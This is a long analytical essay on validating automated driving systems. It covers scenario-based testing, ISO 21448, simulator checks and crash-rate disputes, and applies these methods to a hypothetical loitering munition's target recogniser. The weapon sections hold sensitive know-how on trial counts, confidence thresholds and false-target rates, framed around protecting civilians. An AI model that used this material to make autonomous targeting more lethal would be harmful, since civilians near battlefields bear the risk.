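Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare the two methods. In the model, a car has one fault, which causes a failure in a proportion q of the scenarios the car meets in service. If testing reveals the fault, engineers remove it completely without creating a new one. The better method is the one more likely to reveal the fault with the same number of tests, t.

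If a fault appears in a fraction q of scenarios, testers who run t scenarios at random, on the road or in simulation, will miss it with probability (1 − q)^t. If q is 1 in 10,000 and they run 10,000 scenarios, they have a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault.

In the first example, the fault is spread evenly over all classes of scenario, as a general weakness in recognising objects might be. Each chosen scenario has the same probability, d, of revealing it, so the fault goes undetected through t tests with probability (1 − d)^t. Scenario testing is better than random driving only if d is greater than q. If the chosen scenarios reveal the fault three times as often as random driving does, its chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests falls to 5 per cent. If they reveal it only three tenths as often, perhaps because the testers chose bright, dramatic scenes and the camera performs poorly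 in dull ones, the chance is 74 per cent.

In the second example, the fault appears in only one of n classes, and scenario testers divide their tests equally between the classes. A test within the faulty class is equally likely to reveal the fault under either method, so the method that runs more tests in that class is more likely to find it. With 100 classes and 10,000 tests, scenario testers run 100 tests in each class. Random testing runs more than 100 in the faulty class only if that class makes up over 1 per cent of driving.

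The table gives the results for two faults. Both cause a failure in 1 in 10,000 scenarios overall.

| Share of driving in the faulty class | Failure rate within the class | Chance the fault survives random testing | Chance it survives scenario testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 37% | 95% |

Scenario testing almost always finds the fault in the rare class, because it runs 100 tests there instead of about 10. It usually misses the fault in the common class, where random testing runs about 2,000. (The paper's last sentence on this example names scenario testing as the winner in the common class, but its heading and mathematics show the opposite.)

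Testers who don't know which kind of fault they face can divide their effort. With 5,000 random scenarios and 50 in each class, the chance that a fault goes undetected is 0.3 per cent if it is in the rare class and 59 per cent if it is in the common class. Compared with scenario testing alone, the mixture protects almost as well against the rare kind and much better against the common kind.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out that real cars have many faults, that repairs can introduce new ones, and that simulated scenarios cost far less than road miles. Zhao and colleagues also stress that a simulator's results may differ from those on the road, and propose a way to measure the difference. Their examples refute the idea that carefully chosen scenarios always beat random ones, but do not show which method is better in practice.

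Betschinske and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in their review of methods for reducing test mileage. They distinguish *microscopic risk*, the danger in a single scenario, from *macroscopic risk*, the average danger to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk, and converting their results into macroscopic risk requires knowing how often each scenario occurs.

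Betschinske and colleagues examined whether each method's saving can be calculated, what could invalidate its results, whether its reasoning skips a step, and whether it works without access to the software. Every method had a missing step or another serious weakness. Scenarios can therefore reduce how much road driving a developer needs, but the developer still has to drive on the road to learn how often each situation occurs and to discover situations missing from the catalogue.

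### What a weapon tester could use

A structured catalogue would suit a target recogniser. A functional scenario might be "a tractor pulls a trailer along a road, partly hidden by a hedge". The logical scenario would give ranges for the sensor's distance and viewing angle, the height of the sun and the share of the tractor that is hidden. Testers know that the object is a tractor, so they can score the result without dispute. They would also have to list civilian objects explicitly in the catalogue, and many published tests of target recognition lack such a list.

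The foreseeable behaviour covered by the French guidance has a military equivalent. Civilians in a war may tie mattresses to the roof of a bus or drive close behind an army convoy for protection. Peacetime images are unlikely to show either behaviour, but experts can add both to a catalogue of test scenarios.

Engineers can also search deliberately for failures in target recognition. An algorithm can change the viewing angle or the light step by step, in whichever direction raises a tractor's score for the label "tank". Any false target found this way is useful, even if nobody knows how often it would occur. Engineers can try to correct the error, and if they fail, commanders can rule out using the weapon in the conditions that cause it.

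Estimating the overall false-target rate is harder, because accelerated testing requires an operational profile. Suppose testers believe that 0.5 per cent of the civilian vehicles a weapon meets will be partly hidden. They make these vehicles 50 per cent of the test, 100 times their expected share, and the recogniser completes 299 trials without an error. The testers can then say with 95 per cent confidence that partly hidden vehicles cause a false target in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters overall. Showing this with random trials would take about 30,000 trials without an error.

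If the weapon is used in a wooded area where 5 per cent of civilian vehicles are partly hidden, the same 299 trials support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. The testers can recalculate the weights for the new place without repeating the trials, but someone has to tell them how often vehicles there are partly hidden. A car company can measure this by driving around the city before opening a service, but a military may have no comparable record of a place where it has not yet fought.

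Testers can put an upper limit on the overall false-target rate without knowing how often each combination of object, background and weather occurs. If the rate is below 1 per cent in every combination, it is below 1 per cent for any mixture of them, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. The 17,940 clean trials described earlier, spread evenly over 60 combinations, would support this claim with 95 per cent confidence. Testers need more trials only if they want to approve some combinations even though others fail. The vehicles and views within each combination must still resemble those the weapon will meet.

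Avoiding the operational profile in this way requires many trials. To lower the limit from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent for any mixture, testers would need about 1.8 million trials without an error.

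## What does ISO 21448 require, and can it be applied to a weapon?

ISO 21448 is an international standard for preventing harm from cars that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation they are in. It requires developers to look for such weaknesses, reduce them and argue that the remaining risk is reasonable, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

A weapon cannot formally comply with ISO 21448, because the standard applies only to mass-produced road vehicles. A weapon developer could still follow most of the procedure. The difficult parts would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, finding out about errors in use, and choosing what the weapon should do when its software is uncertain.

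### Harm without a fault

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of a plate of ice on the roof of a lorry. The sensors of a car behind may be unable to detect the ice, which is a *performance insufficiency*, so the car follows too closely. If the ice falls and the car makes the evasive manoeuvre its designers specified, but the manoeuvre is inadequate, the problem is an *insufficiency of specification*. In both cases the ice is the triggering condition, the feature of the scenario that makes a fault-free system behave dangerously.

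An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes a car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. ISO is revising ISO 26262 too, but the two standards will keep their separate roles. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which went to a 12-week ballot in October 2026, still excludes the "nominal performance" of a system.

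ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver thinking the automation is on when it is off, or ceasing to pay attention while supervising it. It excludes deliberate abuse. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The standard also excludes cyberattacks, so *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian detector, leaves out security.

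ISO started work on the standard in 2016. The preliminary version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was mainly for driver assistance such as emergency braking. The 2022 standard also covers cars that need no driver and adds a clause on monitoring after release. ISO decided in October 2025 to revise it, and the second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. The 2022 edition remains in force until the second replaces it.

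The standard is voluntary and leaves developers a lot of freedom. In the 2019 version, only the objectives of each step are binding, and a company can claim compliance by arguing that it has met them. However, Putze and colleagues note that German rules for automated vehicles accept compliance as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### The procedure, step by step

The 2019 version includes an example of a car that brakes automatically when its radar detects an imminent collision. With the monitoring step from 2022 added, the procedure runs as follows:

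1. *Specify the function.* The developer describes what the system should do, where it should work, which sensors it uses and what its known limits are.
2. *Identify the hazards.* Engineers ask what harm the wrong behaviour could do, whatever its cause. If the car brakes for no reason, the vehicle behind may hit it.
3. *Find the triggering conditions.* Engineers work in two directions: from known sensor weaknesses to the scenes that would expose them, and from lists of road conditions to the weaknesses they might reveal. In the example, a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can may produce a radar echo that looks like an obstacle.
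4. *Modify the design.* The developer can improve the sensors or software, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or make misuse harder. Here, the developer limits how hard or how long the car brakes, so that a false alarm does less damage.
5. *Test the known scenarios.* Testers use simulation, a track or the road. In the example, the only known problem that remains is a moving drinks can, which the developer accepts because it is very rare.
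6. *Search for unknown scenarios.* Methods include long drives, fleet tests and randomised inputs. ISO even suggests telling some test drivers that they are checking the sound system, presumably so that they drive as usual.
7. *Judge the residual risk.* Reviewers recommend accepting the system, accepting it conditionally or rejecting it.
8. *Monitor in use.* After release, the developer looks for new problems and resolves them.

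Developers go back to earlier steps whenever a test reveals a problem or a design change could create one.

### The four areas

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the braking system, the four areas might look like this:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A stopped lorry in clear weather, which the car handles correctly | An unusual road sign that nobody has tested but that causes no problem |
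| **Hazardous** | A drinks can that makes the car brake | A radar reflection that nobody has thought of and that makes the car brake |

When a test drive reveals the reflection, the scenario becomes known but is still hazardous. If the engineers then correct the software, the scenario is no longer hazardous. The aim is to make both hazardous areas, known and unknown, acceptably small.

ISO suggests picturing each area's size as its share of all scenarios. Like test coverage, this can mislead, because one common hazardous scenario may cause more harm than a hundred rare ones.

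### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

An *acceptance criterion* states how much risk is tolerable. A *validation target* is a value that testers can check to argue that the system meets the criterion. Betschinske and colleagues point out that only the target depends on the test method. For example, the same limit on collisions could be turned into a target number of road miles or of simulator runs.

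Suppose a company will accept at most one rear-end collision per 10 million miles from unnecessary braking. Most unnecessary braking hurts nobody, because no vehicle is close behind. If one in ten unnecessary braking events leads to a collision, the company can tolerate one such event per million miles.

The 2019 version sets the test distance with the same method as the earlier calculation for clean miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car brakes unnecessarily no more than once per million miles, testers must drive it 3 million miles without that happening. If they counted only collisions, they would need 30 million miles without one.

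The saving depends on the one-in-ten figure. ISO describes estimating it by simulation, using data on the gaps between cars and on drivers' reaction times. If the real figure is one in five, a car that only just meets the target will cause twice as many collisions as the company intended.

Testers must also decide in advance what counts as an event. In ISO's example, an event is braking for more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need. If an event occurs early in the test, restarting the count at zero may not be enough, and the extra distance required can exceed the original test distance.

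*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends dividing an overall criterion into targets for separate classes of scenario. For instance, for every 2 million miles driven in total, a company might allow one unnecessary braking event in tunnels and one elsewhere, which adds up to one event per million miles.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

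A developer can inspect a written rule such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than 10 metres", but a trained recogniser has no such rule for "tractor". Its behaviour depends on its training examples, so errors in those examples can cause it to recognise objects incorrectly.

ISO 21448 covers the weaknesses of machine learning, but *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) goes into more detail. It treats a data set almost as a separate component. Developers analyse how gaps in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the data, collect it, check it against the requirements and maintain it over time. It also covers safety requirements for trained software, system designs that limit the effect of its errors, and the evidence needed to argue that the system is safe.

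ISO is expanding this work into a series. In October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Further parts will cover machine learning and other methods.

This approach suits target recognition well. Requiring the data to include farm machinery would expose the lack of civilian vehicles in many published tests. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 also recommends checking trained software on separately collected data, in case it has learned a coincidence in its training data. Target recognition software, for example, might have learned the background behind the tanks in its training images.

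### A recogniser for armoured vehicles

Other industries use the same approach. A committee is reviewing a draft of ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes an application to railway driving assistance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the 2019 version of ISO 21448 and British defence standards in its references.

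A hypothetical loitering munition uses an infrared camera to find armoured vehicles. Its operating conditions are open farmland in daylight, without rain, snow or fog, inside a search area set by the commander.

**Specifying the function.** This step can be applied to a weapon, but the specification must include legal limits on targets. If the function is specified only as "attack armoured vehicles", the weapon may correctly identify an armoured ambulance as an armoured vehicle and attack it, although the law protects medical vehicles. This would be an insufficiency of specification, which a better camera would not fix. The specification must also cover friendly armoured vehicles and surrendering crews. If the software cannot recognise a surrender, the developer must state this limit so that commanders can account for it.

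**Identifying the hazards.** Here the standard's basic definition has to change. Risk in ISO 21448 combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means injury to people. A weapon is supposed to cause harm, so on this definition a perfect strike on a tank would count as a hazard. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, propose separating three kinds of risk for defence systems:

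- unintended harm caused by the system, such as a strike on a tractor
- intended harm caused by the system, such as a strike on an enemy tank
- harm caused by a threat that the system fails to stop

They would apply ordinary safety engineering to unintended harm and leave intended harm to military decisions under the law of war. The definition of harm would also have to include damage to civilian property, which the car standards leave out but the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets covers.

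Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other terms depend on that one. They suggest basing all the definitions on harm. A weapon developer could do the same, starting from *unintended* harm.

Engineers also consider whether the people involved could avoid the harm. The driver behind a braking car may be able to stop, but a farmer in a tractor can do almost nothing about an approaching munition. Only an operator who can still call off the strike is likely to prevent it.

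### Triggering conditions and design responses

The search for triggering conditions transfers to weapons almost unchanged. Engineers can start from the weaknesses of an infrared camera and look for scenes that expose them, or from a list of what the munition will encounter on farmland. The table gives four general types of triggering condition.

| Triggering condition | Why it can cause an error | Likely error | Possible response |
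|---|---|---|---|
| Partial cover | Trees or buildings hide the features that distinguish a tank from other large vehicles | False or missed target | Look again from another angle, and do not attack if too little is visible |
| Burnt-out hull | A wrecked tank keeps much of its shape | False target | Mark known wrecks on the map and refer doubtful cases to an operator |
| Farm machinery | A harvester can resemble an armoured vehicle in size and heat, and some have tracks | False target | Add farm machinery to the training and test data, and avoid fields at harvest time |
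| Heat haze | Warm, moving air distorts the outline of a distant object | False or missed target | Compare several images, and do not attack if the image is too poor |

A burnt-out hull counts as a false target because it is normally no longer a military objective. Striking it wastes a weapon and may kill people salvaging parts.

Several of these responses require the weapon to hold its fire when its software reports low confidence in a label. This works only if the confidence score falls when the label is likely to be wrong. ISO warns designers to consider wrong results that a subsystem reports with high confidence, because the rest of the system may filter out only the low-confidence ones. If a recogniser gives a harvester a score of 99 per cent for "tank", a rule against attacking below 95 per cent would not stop the weapon from attacking it.

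Adding a second type of sensor can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that the infrared camera and a radar each mistake 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and that the weapon attacks only if both agree. If their errors are independent, the combined false-target rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers could then try to support this rate with 299 error-free trials of each sensor instead of about 30,000 of the whole system.

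The reduction in testing disappears if the same condition affects both sensors. If the radar is also wrong in 10 per cent of the cases in which the camera is wrong, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000. The 2019 version of the standard allows less testing for independent elements, but only if the developer shows that they are independent and accounts for any link between them. The weapon's developer would therefore have to run both sensors on the same objects, including partly hidden ones.

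Limits on use may also have to vary with the scene. *When and How Severely* (2026) studied how sensor noise affects a driving model in six kinds of scenario and found that a single noise limit was too strict for four of them. Likewise, a weapon might tolerate more haze when a vehicle stands alone in a bare field than when it is beside a farmhouse. Separate limits are more useful to commanders, but each needs its own test evidence.

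### Tests for each area

**Known scenarios that are not hazardous**, such as an intact tank or an ordinary tractor on open ground, still need regular tests, including after every software change.

**Known hazardous scenarios** include the four in the table. Testers can fly the sensor over real farm machines and wrecks, with different amounts of cover and haze, and score each result. Herd and colleagues suggest improving the software if performance is poor and the evidence is plentiful. If performance looks adequate but the evidence is thin, they suggest testing that situation more or excluding it from the permitted uses.

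Under the 2019 version of ISO 21448, a triggering condition is acceptable only if the probability of a hazardous event is below the target and no particular scenario fails systematically, so a low average error rate is not enough. If one model of harvester made up 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles and the recogniser mistook it for a tank every time, this would add only 0.01 percentage points to the false-target rate, but anyone driving that model within the weapon's search area would be in great danger. A random sample of 15,000 civilian vehicles would also have a 22 per cent chance of including none of these harvesters.

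**Unknown hazardous scenarios** are harder to find. The developer could run the recogniser in "shadow mode" on reconnaissance aircraft, labelling vehicles but controlling no weapon, and analysts would investigate every false target. If about 3,000 independent, representative encounters produced no new kind of failure, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that unknown problems affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

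It is hard to test a weapon in representative conditions before a war. Farmland in peacetime contains tractors and harvesters, but few burnt-out vehicles or columns of refugees. By the time a developer has access to the battlefield, the fighting may have created hazardous scenarios that did not exist during the tests. The standard also excludes attacks, so it does not cover deliberate deception, which an enemy has good reason to attempt.

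**Unknown scenarios that are not hazardous** need no special tests. Shadow flights will reveal some of them, and testers can add these to the catalogue.

### Misuse by the weapon's own side

The 2019 version of ISO 21448 includes guide words to help engineers think of ways people misuse a system. The guide words transfer easily to weapons, but they need new examples.

| Guide word | Driver | Weapon operator |
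|---|---|---|
| Does not understand | Ignores a warning because its meaning is unclear | Assumes that a score of 90 per cent means nine out of ten such objects are tanks |
| Misjudgement | Trusts the system too much | Approves every proposed target after a long run of correct ones |
| Slip | Loses concentration | Enters the wrong search area |
| Intentional | Leaves the driver's seat | Uses the weapon outside its approved conditions because no other is available |

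Intentional misuse deserves more attention for weapons than for cars. A commander whose troops are under attack may knowingly use a weapon intended for farmland in a town. This is easy to foresee, so the developer should plan for it, even though the car standard excludes deliberate violations of intended use. The developer could, for example, add a map that prevents searches in built-up areas, or a warning that gives the expected number of false targets in the chosen place. A commander can ignore a warning, but a hard block may get soldiers killed if the map is wrong.

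### How much residual risk is acceptable?

Validation targets can be calculated for weapons in the same way. Suppose a military accepts at most one strike on a civilian vehicle per 100 missions, and the munition examines an average of 50 civilian vehicles per mission. These figures are invented and do not represent a legal limit. The false-target rate must then be no higher than 1 in 5,000, and testers need about 15,000 independent trials without a false target to show this with 95 per cent confidence. At the edge of a city, the same criterion requires about 600,000 trials, the figure given earlier.

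In the braking example, the company could tolerate ten unnecessary braking events for each collision it was willing to accept. A weapon whose software decides when to attack has almost no such margin. An operator who reviews each target might provide some margin, but the developer would have to measure how many errors operators catch.

The criterion itself is harder to justify. For cars, ISO suggests starting from crash statistics or from similar systems already in use. Under one principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones. Weapon developers have no such public benchmark, and even if they had one, wartime error rates might be a poor standard of safety.

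GAMAB also allows a developer to offset a higher risk from one hazard with a lower risk from another. For a weapon, this could mean accepting more strikes on civilians in return for fewer missed tanks. Braun and colleagues cite a related concern, "risk subsidy", in which a good overall balance hides unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. Separate limits for false and missed targets would prevent developers from trading one for the other, and separate limits for each setting would reduce risk subsidy.

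Another principle in the standard is to reduce risk until further reduction would cost too much for the benefit. This needs no human benchmark, so it transfers to weapons more easily, but somebody still has to decide how much is too much. Braun and colleagues explain that under the American military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, the authority that buys the system accepts the remaining risk. They note that the people affected by a defence system may not be those who make decisions about it. Civilians near a battlefield, for example, have no say in what risk the buyer accepts.

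Conditional acceptance could let reviewers approve the munition for open fields but not for woods, or suspend its use during the harvest until new tests are complete.

**Monitoring in use** applies least well to weapons. A strike often destroys the evidence, so a false target can enter the records as a destroyed tank. The developer could have the munition transmit its last images before impact for analysts to check. These images would help analysts catch obvious mistakes, but haze or cover that misled the software might also mislead the analysts.

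### Is withholding fire like braking?

A car that cannot continue safely can slow down, stop or pull over. The standard calls the result a *minimal risk condition*. Stopping is usually safer than driving on without knowing what is ahead, but it can still be dangerous, as with the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane and the Cruise car that dragged a woman while pulling over.

Withholding fire resembles braking most closely when the suspected tank poses no immediate threat. The attacker loses an opportunity but can look again, send another aircraft or use a different weapon. If the object turns out to be a harvester, the delay has saved lives and done the attacker little harm.

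The weapon also needs a safe way to end its flight. A loitering munition can circle until it runs out of fuel or battery power, but then it will come down with its explosive on board. An instruction not to attack therefore has to include instructions to return, disarm itself or crash in an empty place. A fast missile may have only seconds to do any of this.

The comparison fails when the tank is about to fire on the weapon's own side. Holding fire then protects a possible civilian but leaves soldiers exposed. Air defence presents a similar problem. Braun and colleagues point out that debris from a successful interception can injure people on the ground, but the incoming missile may kill many more if the defender holds fire.

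The next example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much the threshold matters. With its normal threshold, the recogniser performs as in the earlier desert and city examples, labelling 90 per cent of tanks correctly and mistaking 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. With a stricter threshold, the figures fall to 60 per cent and 0.05 per cent.

| | Edge of a city: 10 tanks, 2,000 civilian vehicles | Front line: 50 tanks, 5 civilian vehicles |
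|---|---|---|
| Missed tanks, normal threshold | 1 | 5 |
| Missed tanks, strict threshold | 4 | 20 |
| False targets, normal threshold | 20 | 0.05 |
| False targets, strict threshold | 1 | 0.0025 |

At the edge of the city, the strict threshold prevents 19 false targets and leaves three more tanks undamaged. At the front line, it leaves 15 more tanks undamaged and prevents only one false target in about 21 such battles. A developer who treats holding fire as the safe choice everywhere would expose soldiers at the front to a large risk for very little benefit to civilians.

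A commander could choose the threshold for each mission, as long as testers have measured both error rates at every permitted setting. But the duty to distinguish still applies when one's own soldiers are in danger. The front-line figures also depend on there being only five civilian vehicles. If 500 people flee through the area in 500 cars, the normal threshold produces five false targets.

Handing the decision to an operator is sometimes a better response than attacking or holding fire. The 2019 version allows a car to return control to its driver, but only if the handover is controllable and adds no risk. A weapon's operator would need a working radio link, a clear enough image and time to look at it. The developer must specify what the weapon does if any of these is missing.

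Engineers cannot make the choice by calculation alone. Braun and colleagues describe the risk from an undefended threat as extremely hard to calculate, because it depends on what other people will do. An alarming enough estimate of that threat could justify almost any number of false targets. The military should therefore set the limit on false targets before anyone estimates what the enemy might do.

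## Can simulation stand in for the road or the battlefield?

Simulation can replace many real tests, but only after testers have checked its results against reality. This check works for failures common enough to turn up in a modest number of real tests, but works poorly for rare failures, which are the main reason to simulate. Weapon testers also lack good real-world data on how civilians behave in war.

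### The case for real exposure

Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who teaches engineering at George Mason University, argued in February 2026 that simulation alone cannot make a machine-learning system ready for use. The paper, written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws on crashes of self-driving cars in California, which it sorts into four categories. The last column of the table adds what a simulator would need to produce each kind of crash.

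| Category | Share of crashes | Example | What a simulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and another car hits it from behind | Realistic sensor errors, such as those that shadows or low sun may cause |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A pedestrian lands in the car's path after another vehicle hits her | People who make realistic mistakes |
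| Missed detection | 10% | The car drives into a pole, a gate or a flooded road | Accurate laser reflections from thin objects and water |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car detects a cyclist but leaves too little room | Realistic bicycle movement |

Cummings dates these figures to 2023, but the underlying study appears to cover a longer period, since Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) describes more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox over two years.

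According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only the two smaller categories, and the two larger ones appeared after the cars were on real roads. Weapon developers who test only in simulation may likewise miss some failures. Cummings therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI, share the cost with private companies, and work with the United Nations and NATO on detailed test protocols.

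Cummings's main example is the Cruise crash in San Francisco. The car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds before it hit the woman, but it sped up as it approached. Its accelerometers registered the impact, but it had no sensors that could detect a person underneath it, and it pulled over with her still there. Engineers can now reproduce this crash in a simulator, but they could have simulated it beforehand only if someone had thought of it.

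Even a well-chosen scenario can miss a failure if the simulator leaves out part of the system. Some simulators give the planning software a correct list of nearby objects. This saves computing time but skips the stage where false detections occur, so the simulated car will never brake for a shadow, however many scenarios the testers run.

### Does a rear-end crash show a false detection?

When a car is hit from behind, it may have braked for something that wasn't there, it may have braked for a real pedestrian, or the driver behind may have been looking at a phone. Telling these cases apart usually requires the car's own record of what it detected, which public crash reports do not include.

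Cummings points out that other vehicles rear-ended the automated car in 50 per cent of its crashes, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. The human figure appears to include crashes in which the driver hit the car in front, so the real difference in shares may be larger than Cummings suggests.

But rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of the total even when they happen less often. In the insurance institute's data, Teoh and colleagues found that another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind in 13 of its 64 reportable driverless crashes, or 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for human drivers. Per mile, however, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. Rear-end crashes make up more of Waymo's total because its rate of other crashes is even further below the human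 rate.

Earlier test cars did have a high rate of being hit from behind. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, studied California crash reports from 2014 to 2020. Other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars fitted with cameras and other recording equipment. Much of the gap came from where the cars drove. In business and industrial areas, where Waymo did most of its testing, the human rate was 7.6 and Waymo's was 10.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

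Goodall also separated cars that were moving when hit from those that had stopped. The table compares all the automated test cars with human drivers in business and industrial areas.

| State of the car when hit | Automated cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Stopped | 8.9 | 1.8 |

Goodall concluded that where and when the cars stopped was a more likely cause than how sharply they braked. For example, a car may wait at a junction when the driver behind expects it to go. This weakens Cummings's explanation but does not rule it out, because a car that has stopped for an imaginary obstacle also counts as stopped.

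More recent data also leave the question open. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that automated cars were stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars, and saw no sign that abrupt braking had distorted the results. But a car hit during hard braking is usually still moving, so abrupt braking could lower the stationary share.

The written accounts have a different weakness, which may hide phantom braking. The companies that operate the cars write the accounts, and Land Line reports that these companies are quick to blame inattentive drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording.

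Phantom braking is a real concern, and in March 2025 NHTSA was investigating Zoox over cars that braked unexpectedly and were hit from behind. Still, the 50 per cent figure is better read as the share of crashes that investigators should check for a false detection than as the share that false detections caused.

### When did the failures come to light?

The pattern of rear-end crashes appeared before companies removed the human driver. Jang cites a 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues of test cars in California, which found that most of the crashes reported between September 2014 and March 2017 were rear-end crashes. Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020.

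This supports Cummings's view that driving on real roads reveals problems, but it also shows that a supervised trial can reveal some of them before release. The military equivalent is to fly a recogniser in shadow mode, as described earlier.

The crash record is weaker evidence for test ranges, because the surprises came from ordinary traffic, where drivers open doors without looking and no one controls where shadows fall. A range has real light and weather, but the testers put most of the people and vehicles there, so in that respect it is closer to a simulator than to a public road.

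### The dispute over crash rates

Waymo's researchers have challenged an earlier calculation by Cummings, which found that the company's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, make four objections:

- Cummings counted every Waymo crash with any damage, but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. In about half of the 63 driverless crashes that Kusano and colleagues examined, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour.
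- The human figure was not corrected for crashes that drivers never report.
- The Waymo figure mixed driverless cars with cars that had a test driver.
- The human figure was a national average. San Francisco's police-reported crash rate is about 40 per cent higher.

Comparing all of a driverless car's crashes with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers can alone make the driverless car look more dangerous. Waymo's driverless cars had 16.5 crashes of any severity per million miles in San Francisco, four times the national police-reported rate of 4.1 for human drivers. When both sides count only police-reported crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 1.7 and the human rate is 5.9, although the Waymo figure is based on only three crashes.

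The comparison is less favourable to Waymo when it includes minor damage for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 16.5 was above the adjusted human estimate of 10.5, though the difference was not statistically significant. Kusano and colleagues say that human benchmarks for minor crashes are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

Cummings's later study shifted its focus from crash rates to causes. Land Line reports that she considered the rates scientifically invalid because self-driving cars had covered so few miles. She still told the magazine that Waymo was "at best" on par with ride-hailing drivers, who she said were four to six times more dangerous than average. The study gave about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo, nearly 1,400 for ride-hailing drivers and 224 for human drivers generally.

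The first objection also seems to apply to these figures. Kusano and colleagues estimate the national human rate at about 900 crashes per 100 million miles, including minor and unreported ones, which is four times the figure of 224. Ride-hailing drivers may also look unusually dangerous partly because their companies report more minor crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber drivers in San Francisco and 14.1 for Waymo's driverless cars. Kusano and colleagues presume that the Uber figure includes crashes with minor damage, although the reporting rule is unclear.

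This dispute is about how safe the cars are, so Cummings could be wrong about the crash rate and still be right that simulation missed important failures.

### Measuring a simulator against the road

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check whether a simulator estimates risk accurately. Testers run a sample of scenarios on the road and comparable ones in the simulator, then compare the failure rates. They decide in advance how large a difference they will accept and how confident they need to be.

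In the example, a "failure" is a near miss. The testers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points.

- On the road, 17 near misses in 500 scenarios give a rate of 0.034.
- In the simulator, 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios give a rate of 0.0225.

The simulated rate is lower by 0.0115. Both rates also vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference is:

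√(0.034 × 0.966 ÷ 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

If the difference is normally distributed around −0.0115 with this standard error, the chance that it lies between −0.02 and 0.02 is 83 per cent. This is below 95 per cent, so the simulator fails.

In the example, the testers respond by doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000. They count 102 near misses, which raises the probability to 91 per cent. Most of this gain comes from the higher near-miss rate in the new results. If the rate had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84 per cent, and unlimited simulation only to about 85 per cent.

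The main source of uncertainty is the small road sample. At the original rates, the testers would need about 2,100 road scenarios instead of 500 to reach 95 per cent. They could also improve the simulator. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a better version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, a rate of 0.029, which is just close enough to pass.

The testers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.69 to 2.98 per cent. This interval describes only the simulator's rate, and it does not include the 3.4 per cent observed on the road, although the simulator has passed the check. Zhao and colleagues say that using such results to judge the real car requires further evidence that the simulator is accurate.

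A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also wide when the rate itself is about 3 per cent. It would be useless for a weapon with a false-target rate of 0.1 per cent, because a simulator that never produced a false target would easily meet it.

### When the real sample contains no failures

Suppose a car fails in 1 out of 10,000 scenarios. A road sample of 500 scenarios then has a 95 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated failure rate is zero. A simulator that cannot reproduce the failure will also give an estimate of zero. The two estimates match, and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so a bad simulator appears to be perfect.

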